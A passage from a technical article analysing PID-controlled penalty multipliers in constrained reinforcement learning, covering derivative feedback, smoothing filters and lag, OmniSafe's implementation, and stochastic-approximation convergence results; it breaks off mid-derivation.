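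With a raw difference, the error lasts for one update, but smoothing and delay spread it over many. OmniSafe's code starts both the running average and the list of past averages at zero, and it keeps comparing the current average with that zero until the list is full. With ρ = 0.9 and a delay of 15, the false rise grows to 79% of the cost at update 15, then fades to 28% ten updates later. Added up over all updates, it is 15 times as large as the one-update error from a raw difference.

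This hardly matters in a run of thousands of updates, but it could distort a run as short as Han's 80 steps. An early penalty may even be useful if the initial policy is dangerous, although its size would depend on K_D and the initial cost rather than on the violation. Starting with the first measured value instead of zero fixes the problem. Sohrabi and colleagues recommend the same for the filter in νPI, so that its first step matches the ordinary integral rule's.

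### Experiments with derivative feedback

Stooke and colleagues tested derivative feedback on DoggoButton1, one of their four-legged robot tasks. Adding it to integral feedback, with or without proportional feedback, removed the overshoot. It also slowed the approach to the limit, which they consider useful when people are monitoring a system and may want to intervene.

In two further experiments, they raised the limit after 5 million simulation steps, from 10 to 35 on PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 on CarButton1. A higher limit lets the multiplier fall and the cost rise. With derivative feedback, the cost rose more gradually and overshot the new limit less. The controller takes differences of the cost rather than of the violation, which would have fallen suddenly when the limit was raised.

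The runs with a raised limit are the cleaner evidence because the limit changed about 376 updates into training. By then, any false rise from the start had long faded and the integral part had had time to absorb a constant bias. On DoggoButton1, the false rise or the bias could explain part of the slower early rise. The delay of 16 updates was also small compared with the roughly 3,000 updates in a run on that task.

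All of these experiments used the smoothed, delayed, one-sided signal, so they can't show which of its features mattered. They provide no evidence that raw differences work in a noisy setting. They also don't compare derivative feedback with a smoothed proportional term strengthened to give the same damping. The batch size was the same throughout.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, use a similar delayed difference of smoothed costs and let the gains change during training. They start from policies trained on recorded data and then continue with only a few episodes per update. Their rule for the derivative gain is

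new K_D = K_D × (1 + γ × standard deviation of recent smoothed costs / their average),

where γ is a positive constant, up to a cap of ten times the initial gain. The idea is to add damping when the cost is volatile. But sampling noise also makes the smoothed costs vary, and the rule can only raise K_D, never lower it. If noise alone keeps the ratio at 5% and γ is 0.1, K_D reaches its cap after about 460 adjustments, even if the true cost never moves. Chen and colleagues expect K_D to level off once the standard deviation stabilises, but by their formula it levels off only at the cap or if the standard deviation goes to zero. A noisier measurement therefore leads to a stronger reaction to noise, which is the reverse of what the arithmetic above recommends.

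Their adaptive controller kept the cost steadier than fixed gains did, but it also lowers K_P and K_I when the average cost is under the limit. This may explain the improvement. Values of γ from 0.01 to 0.5, combined in various ways with the corresponding constants for K_P and K_I, gave similar final results.

The broadest sweep of K_D is in *LOCU* (2026), which proposes a different method for tasks with several constraints and tests PID multipliers for comparison. It tries K_D at 0.01, 0.1 and 1 with two values of K_P and five of K_I, using five random seeds for each combination. Only a narrow range of settings, such as K_I = 0.001, tracked the limits fairly steadily. Each learning curve for K_D averages 50 runs with values of K_I from 0.0001 to 1, so large differences due to K_I could easily hide the effect of K_D. The sweep also has no runs with K_D = 0.

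Another problem is that the formula in *LOCU* adds the three parts to the previous multiplier, whereas Stooke and colleagues compute the multiplier afresh each time. Adding up successive differences gives back the violation, so if the code follows the formula, K_D is a proportional gain and K_P an integral one. The mismatch may be only in the notation, as it is in OmniSafe, where the documentation has a similar formula but the code computes the multiplier afresh.

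Neither Chen and colleagues nor *LOCU* varies the batch size or the measurement noise alongside K_D. *LOCU* does add noise to its training batches in a separate experiment, but only to compare two versions of its method. A simple, direct test would hold K_D fixed, vary the batch size and record the derivative part of the average multiplier while the cost is steady. If the one-sided bias works as calculated here, quadrupling the number of episodes per batch should halve it.

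## Filtering the measurement and the lag it adds

Proportional and derivative feedback pass each measurement error straight into λ, so designers usually smooth the cost first by averaging the newest measurement with older ones. This reduces the noise but adds lag.

### The exponential moving average

The usual choice is an exponential moving average. At each update it keeps a fraction ρ of its old value and adds 1 − ρ of the new measurement:

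s_k = ρs_{k−1} + (1 − ρ)m_k.

Substituting this rule into itself repeatedly gives

s_k = (1 − ρ)(m_k + ρm_{k−1} + ρ²m_{k−2} + …),

so a measurement that is j updates old has weight (1 − ρ)ρʲ. If the errors are independent, the variance of the average is σ² times the sum of the squared weights:

σ²(1 − ρ)²(1 + ρ² + ρ⁴ + …) = σ²(1 − ρ)²/(1 − ρ²) = σ²(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

The lag is the average age of the measurements, using the same weights:

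(1 − ρ)(0 + ρ + 2ρ² + 3ρ³ + …) = ρ/(1 − ρ).

| ρ | Variance divided by | Standard deviation | Lag in updates | Updates to register half of a sudden change | Updates to register 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19 | 0.23σ | 9 | 7 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 39 | 0.16σ | 19 | 14 | 45 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 0.07σ | 99 | 69 | 230 |

Averaging divides the variance by twice the lag plus one, so no value of ρ reduces noise without adding lag. If the cost rises steadily by 0.25 per update, the average with ρ = 0.95 is 4.75 too low. The best ρ therefore depends on how fast the cost drifts.

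Smoothing also reduces the bias from the floor at zero. In the earlier example of a policy that needs no penalty (cost 2 below the limit, σ = 8), proportional feedback with K_P = 1 gave an average multiplier of 2.3 before the policy responded. With ρ = 0.95, the smoothed cost rarely exceeds the limit, and the average multiplier falls to about 0.03.

The formula describes an average that has run for a long time. Lecture notes from Montana State University derive the variance for an average that starts from a fixed value. After i measurements, it is the long-run variance times 1 − ρ²ⁱ, which is smaller because the fixed value has no noise. If the average starts from the first measurement, as Sohrabi and colleagues recommend, that measurement's error fades slowly. With ρ = 0.99, the first measurement still has 45% of the weight after 80 updates, the length of Han's runs. The standard deviation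 is then 0.45σ instead of the long-run 0.07σ, so smoothing this heavy makes little sense in a short run.

### Windows, larger batches and slower multiplier updates

A plain window averages the last N measurements with equal weights. It divides the variance by N and has a lag of (N − 1)/2, the same lag as an exponential average that reduces the variance equally. When 39 updates have passed since a sudden change, a 39-update window contains only new measurements, while the exponential average with ρ = 0.95 still has 14% of its weight on old ones. But the exponential average responds sooner at first and requires storing only one number.

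A larger batch avoids the lag because every output comes from the current policy, but it requires more samples. To divide the variance by 39, Tetteh and Fleming would have to collect 780 episodes per update instead of 20. With a fixed simulation budget, the policy would get one thirty-ninth as many updates.

A designer can also hold λ fixed for N updates, average the measurements from that period and then set λ once. This divides the variance by N, but the lag is twice that of a moving window of the same length. The average is (N − 1)/2 updates old when the controller sets λ, and it ages by another (N − 1)/2 on average while λ stays fixed. The benefit is that the policy's training objective stays the same between changes to λ.

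| How to divide the variance by 39 | Samples per update | Average age of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential average, ρ = 0.95 | unchanged | 19 updates |
| Window of 39 updates | unchanged | 19 updates |
| Larger batch | 39 times as many | 0 updates |
| New multiplier every 39 updates | unchanged | 38 updates |

Setting λ every 39 updates from only the latest batch would be worse still, since it adds delay without reducing the noise at all.

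Stacking two filters removes less noise than their separate effects suggest. If the software already averages the cost over the last five updates before the controller smooths it with ρ = 0.9, the lags add, and the total rises from 9 updates to 11. The variance is divided by about 22, rather than by the product of the separate reductions, 5 × 19 = 95, because successive five-update averages share most of their errors.

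### Why a late correction can push the wrong way

Suppose the cost swings between 10 above the limit and 10 below it in a 40-update cycle that peaks at update 0. A correction based on the current cost pushes down hardest at update 0, when the violation is largest. If the correction arrives 10 updates late, it pushes down hardest at update 10, when the cost is at the limit and already falling, so the cost drops further below the limit than it otherwise would. If the correction arrives 20 updates late, it pushes down hardest at update 20, when the cost is at its lowest.

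The effect of a delay depends on its length as a fraction of the cycle. Engineers call this fraction phase lag and measure it in degrees, with 360 degrees to a cycle. A delay of 10 updates is 90 degrees in a 40-update cycle but only 9 degrees in a 400-update cycle, so a delay that ruins fast corrections can have little effect on slow ones.

An exponential average with ρ = 0.95 delays slow changes by 19 updates. It delays an oscillation with a 40-update cycle by only about 7.5 updates, but that is a phase lag of 67 degrees. It also shrinks the oscillation to 31% of its size, so the correction is weak and late. The policy then adds its own delay, because it responds gradually to λ.

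### Proportional feedback with a filter

The reference loop shows how much this matters. Unfiltered proportional feedback with K_P = 10 was fast but made the true cost as noisy as the measurement. Now let the controller use a smoothed violation:

s_k = ρs_{k−1} + (1 − ρ)(x_k + n_k)

λ_k = λ* + K_P s_k.

The loop equation gives bK_P s_k = (1 − a)x_k − x_{k+1}. Using this to eliminate s leaves

x_{k+1} = (1 − a + ρ − c)x_k − ρ(1 − a)x_{k−1} − cn_k, where c = bK_P(1 − ρ).

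With a = 0.05, b = 0.1, K_P = 10 and ρ = 0.95, this is

x_{k+1} = 1.85x_k − 0.9025x_{k−1} − 0.05n_k.

Without noise, a solution that is multiplied by a factor z at each update must satisfy z² − 1.85z + 0.9025 = 0. The roots are complex, so the violation oscillates. Their magnitude is √0.9025 = 0.95, so the swings shrink by 5% per update, to about 36% of their initial size after 20 updates. The oscillation advances by an angle θ per update, where cos θ = 1.85/(2 × 0.95). This gives θ ≈ 0.23 radians and a period of 2π/0.23, or about 27 updates.

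Running the equation step by step confirms this. If the violation starts at 10 and the filter at zero, the cost is below the limit by update 7. The smoothed violation is still positive, so the penalty keeps lowering the cost. The cost falls to 5.2 below the limit at update 12, then rises to 2.6 above it at update 26.

For the noise, write φ = 1.85 and q = 0.9025. The standard variance formula for such a series gives

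Var(x) = c²σ²(1 + q)/[(1 − q)((1 + q)² − φ²)] = 0.248σ²,

a standard deviation of 0.50σ. The filter divides the measurement's standard deviation by 6.2, but the noise in the true cost only halves. Errors that happen to vary over about 27 updates set off the loop's own oscillation, which takes a long time to die out.

The next table varies ρ with K_P still at 10. The last four columns describe the noise-free recovery from a violation of 10.

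| ρ | Std. dev. of violation | Std. dev. of multiplier | First update below the limit | Largest overshoot | Period | Updates for swings to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00σ | 14σ | 1 | 0.5 | none | under 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.74σ | 6.1σ | 2 | 2.6 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.58σ | 1.9σ | 5 | 4.9 | 19 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 0.50σ | 1.2σ | 7 | 5.2 | 27 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 0.28σ | 0.32σ | 14 | 4.4 | 63 | 23 |

The filter's clearest benefit is a steadier multiplier. Reducing the gain works better for steadying the true cost. Without a filter, K_P = 1 gave a violation noise of only 0.19σ, and integral feedback can remove the lasting violation that the lower gain leaves.

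Filtering is much more attractive at K_P = 1. Smoothing with ρ = 0.95 cuts the multiplier's noise from 1.02σ to 0.13σ and the violation's from 0.19σ to 0.13σ. With smoothing, a violation takes 12 updates instead of 7 to fall to a third of its initial size, and a violation of 10 overshoots by only 1.4.

The filtered loop also tolerates little extra delay. At K_P = 10 and ρ = 0.95, using outputs one update older doubles the time the swings take to halve, and using outputs two updates older keeps them from ever dying out. Without the filter, one extra update is enough to keep the swings from dying out. When outputs are eight updates old, the filter raises the highest stable K_P only from about 2.1 to 2.8.

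### Smoothing in the OmniSafe code

Stooke and colleagues used ρ = 0.95 for the proportional part, and ρ = 0.9 with a 15-update difference for the derivative part. These settings appear in a table in their appendix, but the main algorithm has no smoothing, so implementing it as printed produces a much noisier controller.

At each update, the controller in OmniSafe receives the average episode cost and carries out these steps:

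1. It subtracts the limit from the cost to get the violation.
2. It multiplies the violation by K_I, adds the result to the integral part and raises the integral part to zero if it is negative. This step uses the unsmoothed violation.
3. It updates a running average of the violation for the proportional part.
4. It updates a separate running average of the cost for the derivative part.
5. It subtracts the oldest stored average from the current cost average and replaces a negative difference with zero.
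6. It adds K_P times the smoothed violation, the integral part and K_D times the difference. If the total is negative, the multiplier is zero.
7. It applies any upper cap, then stores the current cost average for later comparisons.

Leaving the integral part unsmoothed is sensible because a running sum already averages out noise. In the reference loop with integral feedback alone, smoothing the integral's input with ρ = 0.95 would lower the stability limit on K_I from 0.5 to about 0.05. At K_I = 0.01, smoothing would also slightly raise the noise in the true cost, from 0.10σ to 0.11σ.

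The running average of the violation starts at zero, as if the cost had started at the limit. This is more neutral than starting the cost average at zero, which causes the false rise described earlier, but it delays the response to an unsafe initial policy. With ρ = 0.95, if the cost starts 25 above the limit, the smoothed violation after the first batch is only 1.25.

The caps on the integral part and the multiplier depend on two switches, diff_norm and sum_norm. With diff_norm on, the code keeps both values between 0 and 1. That range suits a multiplier used directly as the cost's share of the objective, an option that Stooke and colleagues suggest but leave for future work. With only sum_norm on, the multiplier has no cap. With both switches off, the code caps the multiplier at a chosen maximum but does not cap the integral part.

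That last case can cause a long delay of its own, which engineers call integrator windup. Suppose the maximum is 5, K_I = 0.01 and the cost stays 20 above the limit for 50 updates. Ignoring the other two parts, the multiplier reaches its maximum after 25 updates, but the integral part keeps growing to 10. If the cost then drops to 10 below the limit, the integral part loses 0.1 per update, so the multiplier stays at its maximum for another 50 updates.

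Sundström, Hägglund and colleagues, in *Reference Implementation of the PID Controller*, avoid windup by adding changes in the three parts to the previous output and then clipping the result. The next update starts from the clipped output, so no hidden sum can build up beyond the cap. This has a drawback for a noisy safety multiplier, which often sits at zero. Suppose K_P = 0.1, the multiplier is zero and one lucky batch has a measured cost 10 below normal. The proportional change is −1, which the clipping cancels. When the cost returns to normal in the next batch, the change of +1 raises the multiplier to 1, although the cost never exceeded its limit.

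### Choosing the filter and the gains together

In the reference loop, the same filter caused large swings at K_P = 10 but worked well at K_P = 1. Control engineers have studied this interaction between filter and gain in industrial processes, where measurement noise makes the controller move valves and motors constantly, which wears them out.

According to *Simultaneous design of proportional–integral–derivative controller and measurement filter by optimisation* (Soltesz, Grimholt and Skogestad, 2016), designers usually choose the gains first and the filter afterwards, or the reverse. This works if the filter reacts much faster than the controller. Otherwise the filter also changes how well the controller performs and how much error in the model it can safely tolerate.

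They instead used a program to choose both at once. It minimised the total absolute error after a sudden disturbance, while limiting noise in the controller's output and sensitivity to modelling errors. Their main example was a process whose delay and response time were both 1 time unit.

| Allowed output variance, relative to the measurement noise | Proportional gain | Integral gain | Derivative gain | Filter time constant | Relative error |
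|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.22 | about 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 1.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 1.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 1.57 |

Moderate noise reduction worsens control only slightly here, but the last tenfold reduction worsens it far more than the one before. As the filter gets slower, the best proportional and integral gains fall, while the best derivative gain hardly changes. The original gains would therefore not be the best ones to use with the slowest filter.

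In *Design of Measurement Noise Filters for PID Control*, Segovia, Hägglund and Åström design the filter and controller together. They choose a filter, treat it as part of the process, recalculate the controller gains and repeat until the values converge. The filter mostly acts like extra delay. In one example it raised the apparent delay from 0.075 to 0.083. Under their most cautious tuning method, this lowered the proportional gain from 6.4 to 5.8, and the error after a disturbance grew by 17%.

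They also warn that the proportional part tends to disappear when the filter's time constant approaches the ratio K_P/K_I. This may explain why proportional feedback stopped helping in the Safety Gym experiments when K_I was above about 0.1. With K_P = 1 and K_I = 0.1, the ratio is 10 updates and the filter's time constant is about 20. The smoothed proportional response is then at most about half as strong as the integral response, whatever the period of the oscillation. At K_I = 0.001, it can be about 50 times as strong.

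The industrial rules for choosing the filter are harder to apply to constrained training. Segovia and colleagues recommend a time constant of about 5% of the time scale on which the controller acts. In the reference loop with K_P = 1, that is roughly 0.6 updates, which would cut the noise variance by only about 30%. Soltesz and colleagues could use a short filter because their simulated controller took 100 measurements in the time the process needed to respond. A policy that settles over 20 updates supplies only about 20 in that time. Constrained training therefore needs a much slower filter for the same noise reduction, and its time scale inevitably overlaps with the controller's.

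A steel-belt factory shows a more favourable case. Hägglund's *Signal Filtering in PID Control* describes a machine that centred long belts on rotating cylinders, a task that could take up to four hours. The belt's position oscillated once per revolution, about every 100 seconds in the test used for the design. The target was to centre the belt within fifteen revolutions, so the controller could work more than ten times as slowly as the oscillation. Hägglund used a computer program to choose the proportional gain, the integral gain and a filter with an 80-second time constant together. In one recorded case, the belt was centred after about five revolutions. Sampling noise in a cost measurement has no fixed period, and a filter can't separate its slow variations from real changes in the policy.

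A controller can undo some of the lag in a measurement that has already been smoothed. Hägglund does this for a temperature sensor with a built-in 2-second filter by adding a second filter that shortens the time constant to 0.5 seconds. The same method can turn an exponential average with ρ = 0.95 into one with ρ = 0.8. The lag falls from 19 updates to 4, but the variance rises from σ²/39 to σ²/9.

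### What a second filter adds

Passing the smoothed signal through another filter makes the two together a second-order filter, which suppresses fast variations more steeply. In *Control Signal Constraints and Filter Order Selection for PI and PID Controllers*, Larsson and Hägglund optimised controllers with filters of different orders under the same limits on noise and robustness. The table gives the total absolute error after a disturbance for two of their processes.

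| Controller | Filter order | Error, simpler process | Error, more complex process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional and integral | none | 1.15 | 5.24 |
| Proportional and integral | 1 | 0.77 | 5.24 |
| Proportional and integral | 2 | 0.76 | 5.24 |
| With derivative | 1 | 0.77 | 4.45 |
| With derivative | 2 | 0.55 | 3.05 |
| With derivative | 3 | 0.59 | 3.13 |
| Flexible high-order controller | built in | 0.47 | 2.34 |

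On the simpler process, a first-order filter improved performance by letting the optimiser double the proportional gain, from 0.69 to 1.38, without exceeding the noise limits. On the more complex process, the noise limits didn't constrain the proportional-integral controller, so a filter gave no benefit.

Derivative feedback benefits from a second-order filter because taking a rate of change amplifies fast variations. A first-order filter only stops this amplification from growing with frequency, while a second-order filter weakens the fastest variations. With a first-order filter on the simpler process, the best derivative gain was zero. A third-order filter did not reduce the error further.

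Exponential averages follow the same pattern. Two successive averages with ρ = 0.9 have a total lag of 18 updates and divide the variance by 38. A single average with the same lag divides it by 37, so proportional feedback gains almost nothing from the second average. But the noise in the difference between consecutive smoothed values is 0.053σ with the single average and 0.017σ with the double one.

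The 15-update comparison used by Stooke and colleagues already provides most of this benefit. The difference between two averages 15 updates apart is the sum of the 15 consecutive differences between them, so dividing it by 15 gives their unweighted average. The division also reduces the noise from 0.29σ in the difference to 0.019σ per update in the estimated trend, close to the figure for the double average.

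Sundström and colleagues pass the whole measurement through a single second-order filter, which gives both the smoothed value and its rate of change. They see no practical disadvantage in using this filter even without derivative feedback, and they treat its time constant as a fourth setting to choose alongside the three gains. In OmniSafe, by contrast, each part of the multiplier uses data of a different age, so changing one gain also changes how much of the multiplier depends on old data.

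## What stochastic approximation proves about noisy loops

With fixed gains, measurement noise keeps moving the multiplier indefinitely. Stochastic approximation is the theory of iterative methods that take small steps based on noisy observations. It gives conditions under which such a method converges exactly and describes how far it strays when the step size is constant.

### Steps that shrink

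Robbins and Monro founded the theory in 1951. They wanted to find the value θ* at which some average quantity f(θ*) is zero, using only noisy samples of f. *The ODE Method for Asymptotic Statistics in Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents their method in this form:

θ_{k+1} = θ_k + α_k(f(θ_k) + noise).

Apart from the floor at zero, the ordinary multiplier rule is an example. There θ is λ, f is the violation and the step size α_k is K_I. The classical theory lets the steps shrink and sets two conditions on them:

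α_1 + α_2 + α_3 + … = ∞ and α_1² + α_2² + α_3² + … < ∞.

The first condition lets λ move as far as it needs to. Steps of α_k = 0.1/k² don't meet it. They add up to about 0.16, so if the violation never exceeds 10, λ can't rise by more than about 1.6 apart from noise, even if λ* is 5. The second condition limits the effect of noise. An independent error with variance σ² at update k adds α_k²σ² to the variance of the accumulated noise, so the total is finite and the amount added by later updates shrinks to zero. Steps proportional to 1/k meet both conditions.

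The reference loop shows the averaging exactly. Assume that the policy settles completely after each change in λ, so the violation is −2(λ − λ*). Write e_k for λ_k − λ*, leave out the floor at zero and choose α_k = 1/(2k). Then

e_{k+1} = (1 − 1/k)e_k + n_k/(2k).

Multiplying by k gives k·e_{k+1} = (k − 1)e_k + n_k/2. Each update therefore adds n_k/2 to a running total, and

e_{k+1} = ½ × (the average of the first k errors).

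Its standard deviation is σ/(2√k). With σ = 2, that is 0.1 after 100 updates and 0.01 after 10,000.

The conditions do not guarantee any particular speed of convergence. Steps of 0.01/k also satisfy them, but after a million updates λ would still be about three quarters as far from λ* as it was at the start.

Shrinking steps also make the loop stop reacting. With α_k = 1/(2k), if λ* rises by 1 at update 10,000, half of the resulting error remains at update 20,000. That is too slow for a controller that has to follow a changing policy, which is a good reason to keep the gain fixed.

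### Following a differential equation

A computer can solve the differential equation θ′ = f(θ) approximately by Euler's method, which repeatedly adds a small multiple of f(θ) to θ. The Robbins–Monro rule does the same with noisy values of f.

To compare the two, imagine a clock that advances by α_k at update k. Over a stretch of length T on this clock, the errors add a variance of σ² times the sum of the squared steps, which is at most

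σ² × T × (the largest step in the stretch).

As the steps shrink, this bound goes to zero, and the noisy path follows the smooth one more closely. If every solution of the differential equation converges to θ*, the noisy method does too. For the multiplier with a fully settled policy, the equation is λ′ = −2(λ − λ*), so λ approaches λ* exponentially.

This argument fails if the noisy path can run off to infinity, so a proof must first show that it stays bounded. Borkar and Meyn gave a test for this in 2000. *A Generalization of the Borkar-Meyn Theorem for Stochastic Recursive Inclusions* (2015) lists its conditions. Besides the two conditions on step sizes, they are:

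- f is Lipschitz, meaning that its change is at most a constant times the change in θ.
- The limit f_∞(θ) = lim f(cθ)/c exists as c → ∞, and the convergence is uniform on bounded sets.
- Every solution of θ′ = f_∞(θ) converges to zero, and solutions that start near zero stay near it.
- Given everything that has happened so far, the noise has mean zero and a variance of at most L(1 + |θ|²) for some constant L.

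The function f_∞ describes the average motion of θ when θ is very large. The test requires this motion to lead back towards the centre from every direction. If it does, the iterates stay bounded with probability one.

The reference loop passes the test. Its f(λ) = −2(λ − λ*), so f(cλ)/c = −2λ + 2λ*/c, which tends to −2λ as c grows. A real safety constraint fails the test because the measured quantity is bounded. A flag rate, for example, stays between 0 and 1, so the violation stays within fixed bounds however large λ becomes. Dividing the violation by c therefore gives zero in the limit, and the resulting equation, λ′ = 0, keeps λ constant. The multiplier may still be well behaved, but proving it takes another argument, and the usual solution is to cap λ.

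The original Borkar–Meyn theorem also requires independent noise. In reinforcement learning, successive samples often depend on each other, as a robot's position does from one moment to the next. Such noise is Markovian if the next sample depends on the past only through the current one. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) extends the theorem to Markovian noise.

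### A fast policy and a slow multiplier

Constrained training updates the policy and the multiplier at the same time. In 1997 Borkar analysed methods that update two quantities at different speeds, and in 2005 applied the idea to constrained decision problems. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) uses it to prove that its algorithm, RCPO, converges.

Let η_k be the step size of the policy and α_k that of the multiplier. Both must satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions, and in addition

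α_k/η_k → 0.

The multiplier therefore becomes ever slower relative to the policy. The proof then treats the two separately:

1. While the policy learns, λ hardly moves, so the proof treats it as constant. The policy's parameters θ follow a differential equation that climbs the Lagrangian L and settle at some point θ(λ).
2. By the time λ has moved noticeably, the policy has settled again. The multiplier therefore follows λ′ = J_C(θ(λ)) − d, with λ kept between zero and a cap.
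3. The multiplier can come to rest only where the cost equals the limit, or at zero with the cost within the limit, or at the cap with the cost still too high.

*Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two-timescale stochastic approximation to a nested loop in which the outer loop doesn't wait for the inner loop to finish.

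The separation slows the correction of violations. In the reference loop with K_I = 0.001, the multiplier approaches λ* about 25 times as slowly as the policy settles. If λ* rises by 1, the violation peaks at 1.8 and then takes about 330 updates to halve. Stooke and colleagues make the same point about the convergence proofs, noting that a slow multiplier may allow many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

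The next table combines the assumptions of Tessler and colleagues with the standard ones that Mahadevan and colleagues set out.

| Assumption | Purpose in the proof | In deep training |
|---|---|---|
| Steps have an infinite sum and their squares a finite one | Lets the method reach the solution and removes noise | Fails with fixed gains |
| α_k/η_k goes to zero | Lets the policy settle before λ moves | Fails with fixed gains, though the ratio may be small |
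| Parameters and λ stay bounded | Keeps the noisy path near the smooth one | λ often has a cap, but network weights usually don't |
| Errors have mean zero given the past | Lets errors cancel | Fails with a biased classifier or old outputs |
| Updates are Lipschitz in the parameters | Gives the differential equation a single solution | Fails for common networks, whose gradients can jump |
| The policy has one resting point for each λ | Makes the cost a definite function of λ | Fails, because networks can settle in many places |
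| Average reward is bounded | Keeps the objective finite | Holds for finite episodes with bounded rewards |
| Every local minimum of the cost meets the limit | Ensures that the final policy is safe | Nobody can check this for a large network |

The safety guarantee depends on the last assumption. Tessler and colleagues write that without it, the algorithm may settle at a point that violates the constraint, and the penalty only discourages unsafe behaviour.

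Mahadevan and colleagues remove one item from the list by proving that two-speed methods with Markovian noise stay bounded even when the parameters are not forced to stay inside a fixed region. Earlier proofs usually bounded the fast variable by the current value of the slow one. Theirs bounds it by the largest value the slow variable has reached so far, which is easier to establish. However, they still require a single resting point at each speed and use the scaling test that a multiplier on bounded costs fails.

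The experiments of Tessler and colleagues also depart from their own theory. In a grid world with a simulated Mars rover, the policy's learning rate was 0.001 and the multiplier's was 0.000025, and the paper mentions no decay for either. On six simulated robots, the multiplier's rate started at 0.0000005 and shrank by one part in a billion at each update, which is at most 0.1% over a run of a million samples. If training continued forever, the rates would add up to only 500, so this schedule breaks the first Robbins–Monro condition, while a fixed rate breaks the second. RCPO also trains a critic, a network that predicts future reward and penalty. The proof needs the critic to learn faster than the policy, but the critic's learning rate was half the policy's in both sets of experiments.

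The method still worked fairly well. The robots had a limit of 25% on average motor torque. Three ended 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points over the limit, two just under it, and one almost ten points below it.

### Constant steps leave a cloud

With a constant step size α, the iterates keep moving in a cloud around the solution. For the multiplier with a fully settled policy and no floor, e_{k+1} = (1 − 2α)e_k + αn_k. In the long run the variance must be the same before and after an update, which gives

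Var(λ) = ασ²/[4(1 − α)].

The width of the cloud is therefore roughly σ√α/2. At α = 0.01, the width is 0.05σ and an initial error halves every 34 updates. Reducing α to 0.0025 halves the width, but the error then takes 138 updates to halve.

The long-run average of the iterates can also differ from the solution. Allmeier and Gast (2024) prove in *Computing the Bias of Constant-step Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Noise* that for smooth problems this bias is αV plus terms of order α², where α is the step size and V is a constant that depends on the problem. Their proof covers data whose distribution depends on the current parameters, as it does when a policy generates its own training data. Averaging the iterates over a long run removes the variance but not the bias.

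Running the method twice, with steps α and 2α, and combining the results can cancel much of the bias. If the long-run averages are A₁ and A₂, then 2A₁ − A₂ removes the αV term. This is useful for estimating a number such as λ*. It would make little sense for the weights of two separately trained networks, which may have converged to different solutions.

Correlated samples change both the width and the centre of the cloud. For small steps, the width depends on

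σ²(1 + 2r₁ + 2r₂ + …),

where r_j is the correlation between errors j updates apart. If the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring errors and halves with each further update, the variance triples. The same formula explains why smoothing adds little to integral feedback. A five-update moving average divides σ² by five but makes the bracket equal to five.

The shift in the centre appears even in linear problems. *Bias and Extrapolation in Markovian Linear Stochastic Approximation with Constant Stepsizes* (2022) finds a bias with Markovian samples that independent samples don't cause. To see where it comes from, let the strength of the response vary randomly:

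e_{k+1} = (1 − αA_k)e_k + αn_k.

In the long run the mean of e stays constant, so the mean of A_k e_k must be zero. With independent samples, A_k is unrelated to e_k, and the mean of e is zero too. With correlated samples, A_k is related to earlier errors that e_k still contains. To leading order, the mean of e is then

−(α/A) × [Cov(A_k, n_{k−1}) + Cov(A_k, n_{k−2}) + …],

where A is the average of A_k. The bias is again proportional to the step.

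*Prelimit Coupling and Steady-State Convergence of Constant-stepsize Nonsmooth Contractive SA* (2024) shows that the bias can be larger if the average update is not differentiable at the solution. For a small step size α, it can be proportional to √α instead of α. *Steady-State Convergence of Stochastic Approximation* (Zhang and Xie, 2026) extends this result to Markovian noise. It also proves that, for smooth problems, the distribution of the iterates approaches a bell curve as the step size shrinks.

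The floor at zero is such a kink. Suppose λ* is exactly zero and the policy settles fully. The floor folds the cloud onto its positive half, and the average multiplier becomes

(σ√α/2) × √(2/π) ≈ 0.40σ√α.

With α = 0.01 and σ = 2, this bias is about 0.08. Making it ten times smaller requires a step 100 times smaller. If the policy is safe by a clear margin, the random walk at the floor gives the smaller bias derived earlier, which is proportional to the step.

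### Two speeds with constant steps

Noise in the policy's updates still affects a slow multiplier. *Two-Timescale Linear Stochastic Approximation* (Kwon, Dotson and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in linear problems with correlated samples, the slow variable's variance is proportional to its own step size, but its bias also grows with the fast variable's step size. The fast variable's errors are slightly biased, and the slow variable accumulates that bias.

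With a fast step of 0.01 and a slow step of 0.0001, the variance and squared bias of the slow variable, here the multiplier, are both of order 0.0001. Reducing the slow step further lowers only the variance.

Nonlinear problems can be worse. Lamouri, Baudry and Gast (2026), in *The Bias of Nonlinear Two-Time-scale Stochastic Approximation under Constant Step-Sizes*, prove that the mean squared error of both variables is at most of order

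η + α²/η²,

where η is the fast step and α the slow one. The second term arises because the fast variable lags behind its moving target. It is no larger than the first if α ≤ η^1.5, so a fast step of 0.01 calls for a slow step of at most 0.001.

The first term does not depend on the slow step. Lamouri and colleagues construct an example in which the slow variable's mean squared error really is of order η, however slowly the variable moves. With η = 0.01, a typical error is of order 0.1, compared with a bias of order 0.01 in the linear case.

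This can happen when the cost has a kink. Suppose a robot's best path runs along the edge of a hazard, and the cost is zero on the safe side and rises on the other. Random changes in the policy shift the path to both sides, but only shifts toward the hazard change the cost. The average cost therefore rises in proportion to the size of the changes, which is of order √η. The multiplier must rise to offset this, no matter how small K_I is.

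The bound may be loose for smoother problems. In one simulation the slow variable's error was smaller than the bound, and Lamouri and colleagues suspect this is because the updates were differentiable. They also found no example that satisfies all their assumptions and needs the α²/η² term.

### Fresh noise in the multiplier

All of these results assume that the multiplier changes slowly. Proportional feedback breaks this assumption, because a measurement error n_k immediately moves λ by K_P n_k, even if K_I is tiny.

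A change of variables repairs the argument for the reference loop. Let μ_k be the part of the multiplier that comes from the running sum, so λ_k = μ_k + K_P(x_k + n_k). Substituting this into the loop gives

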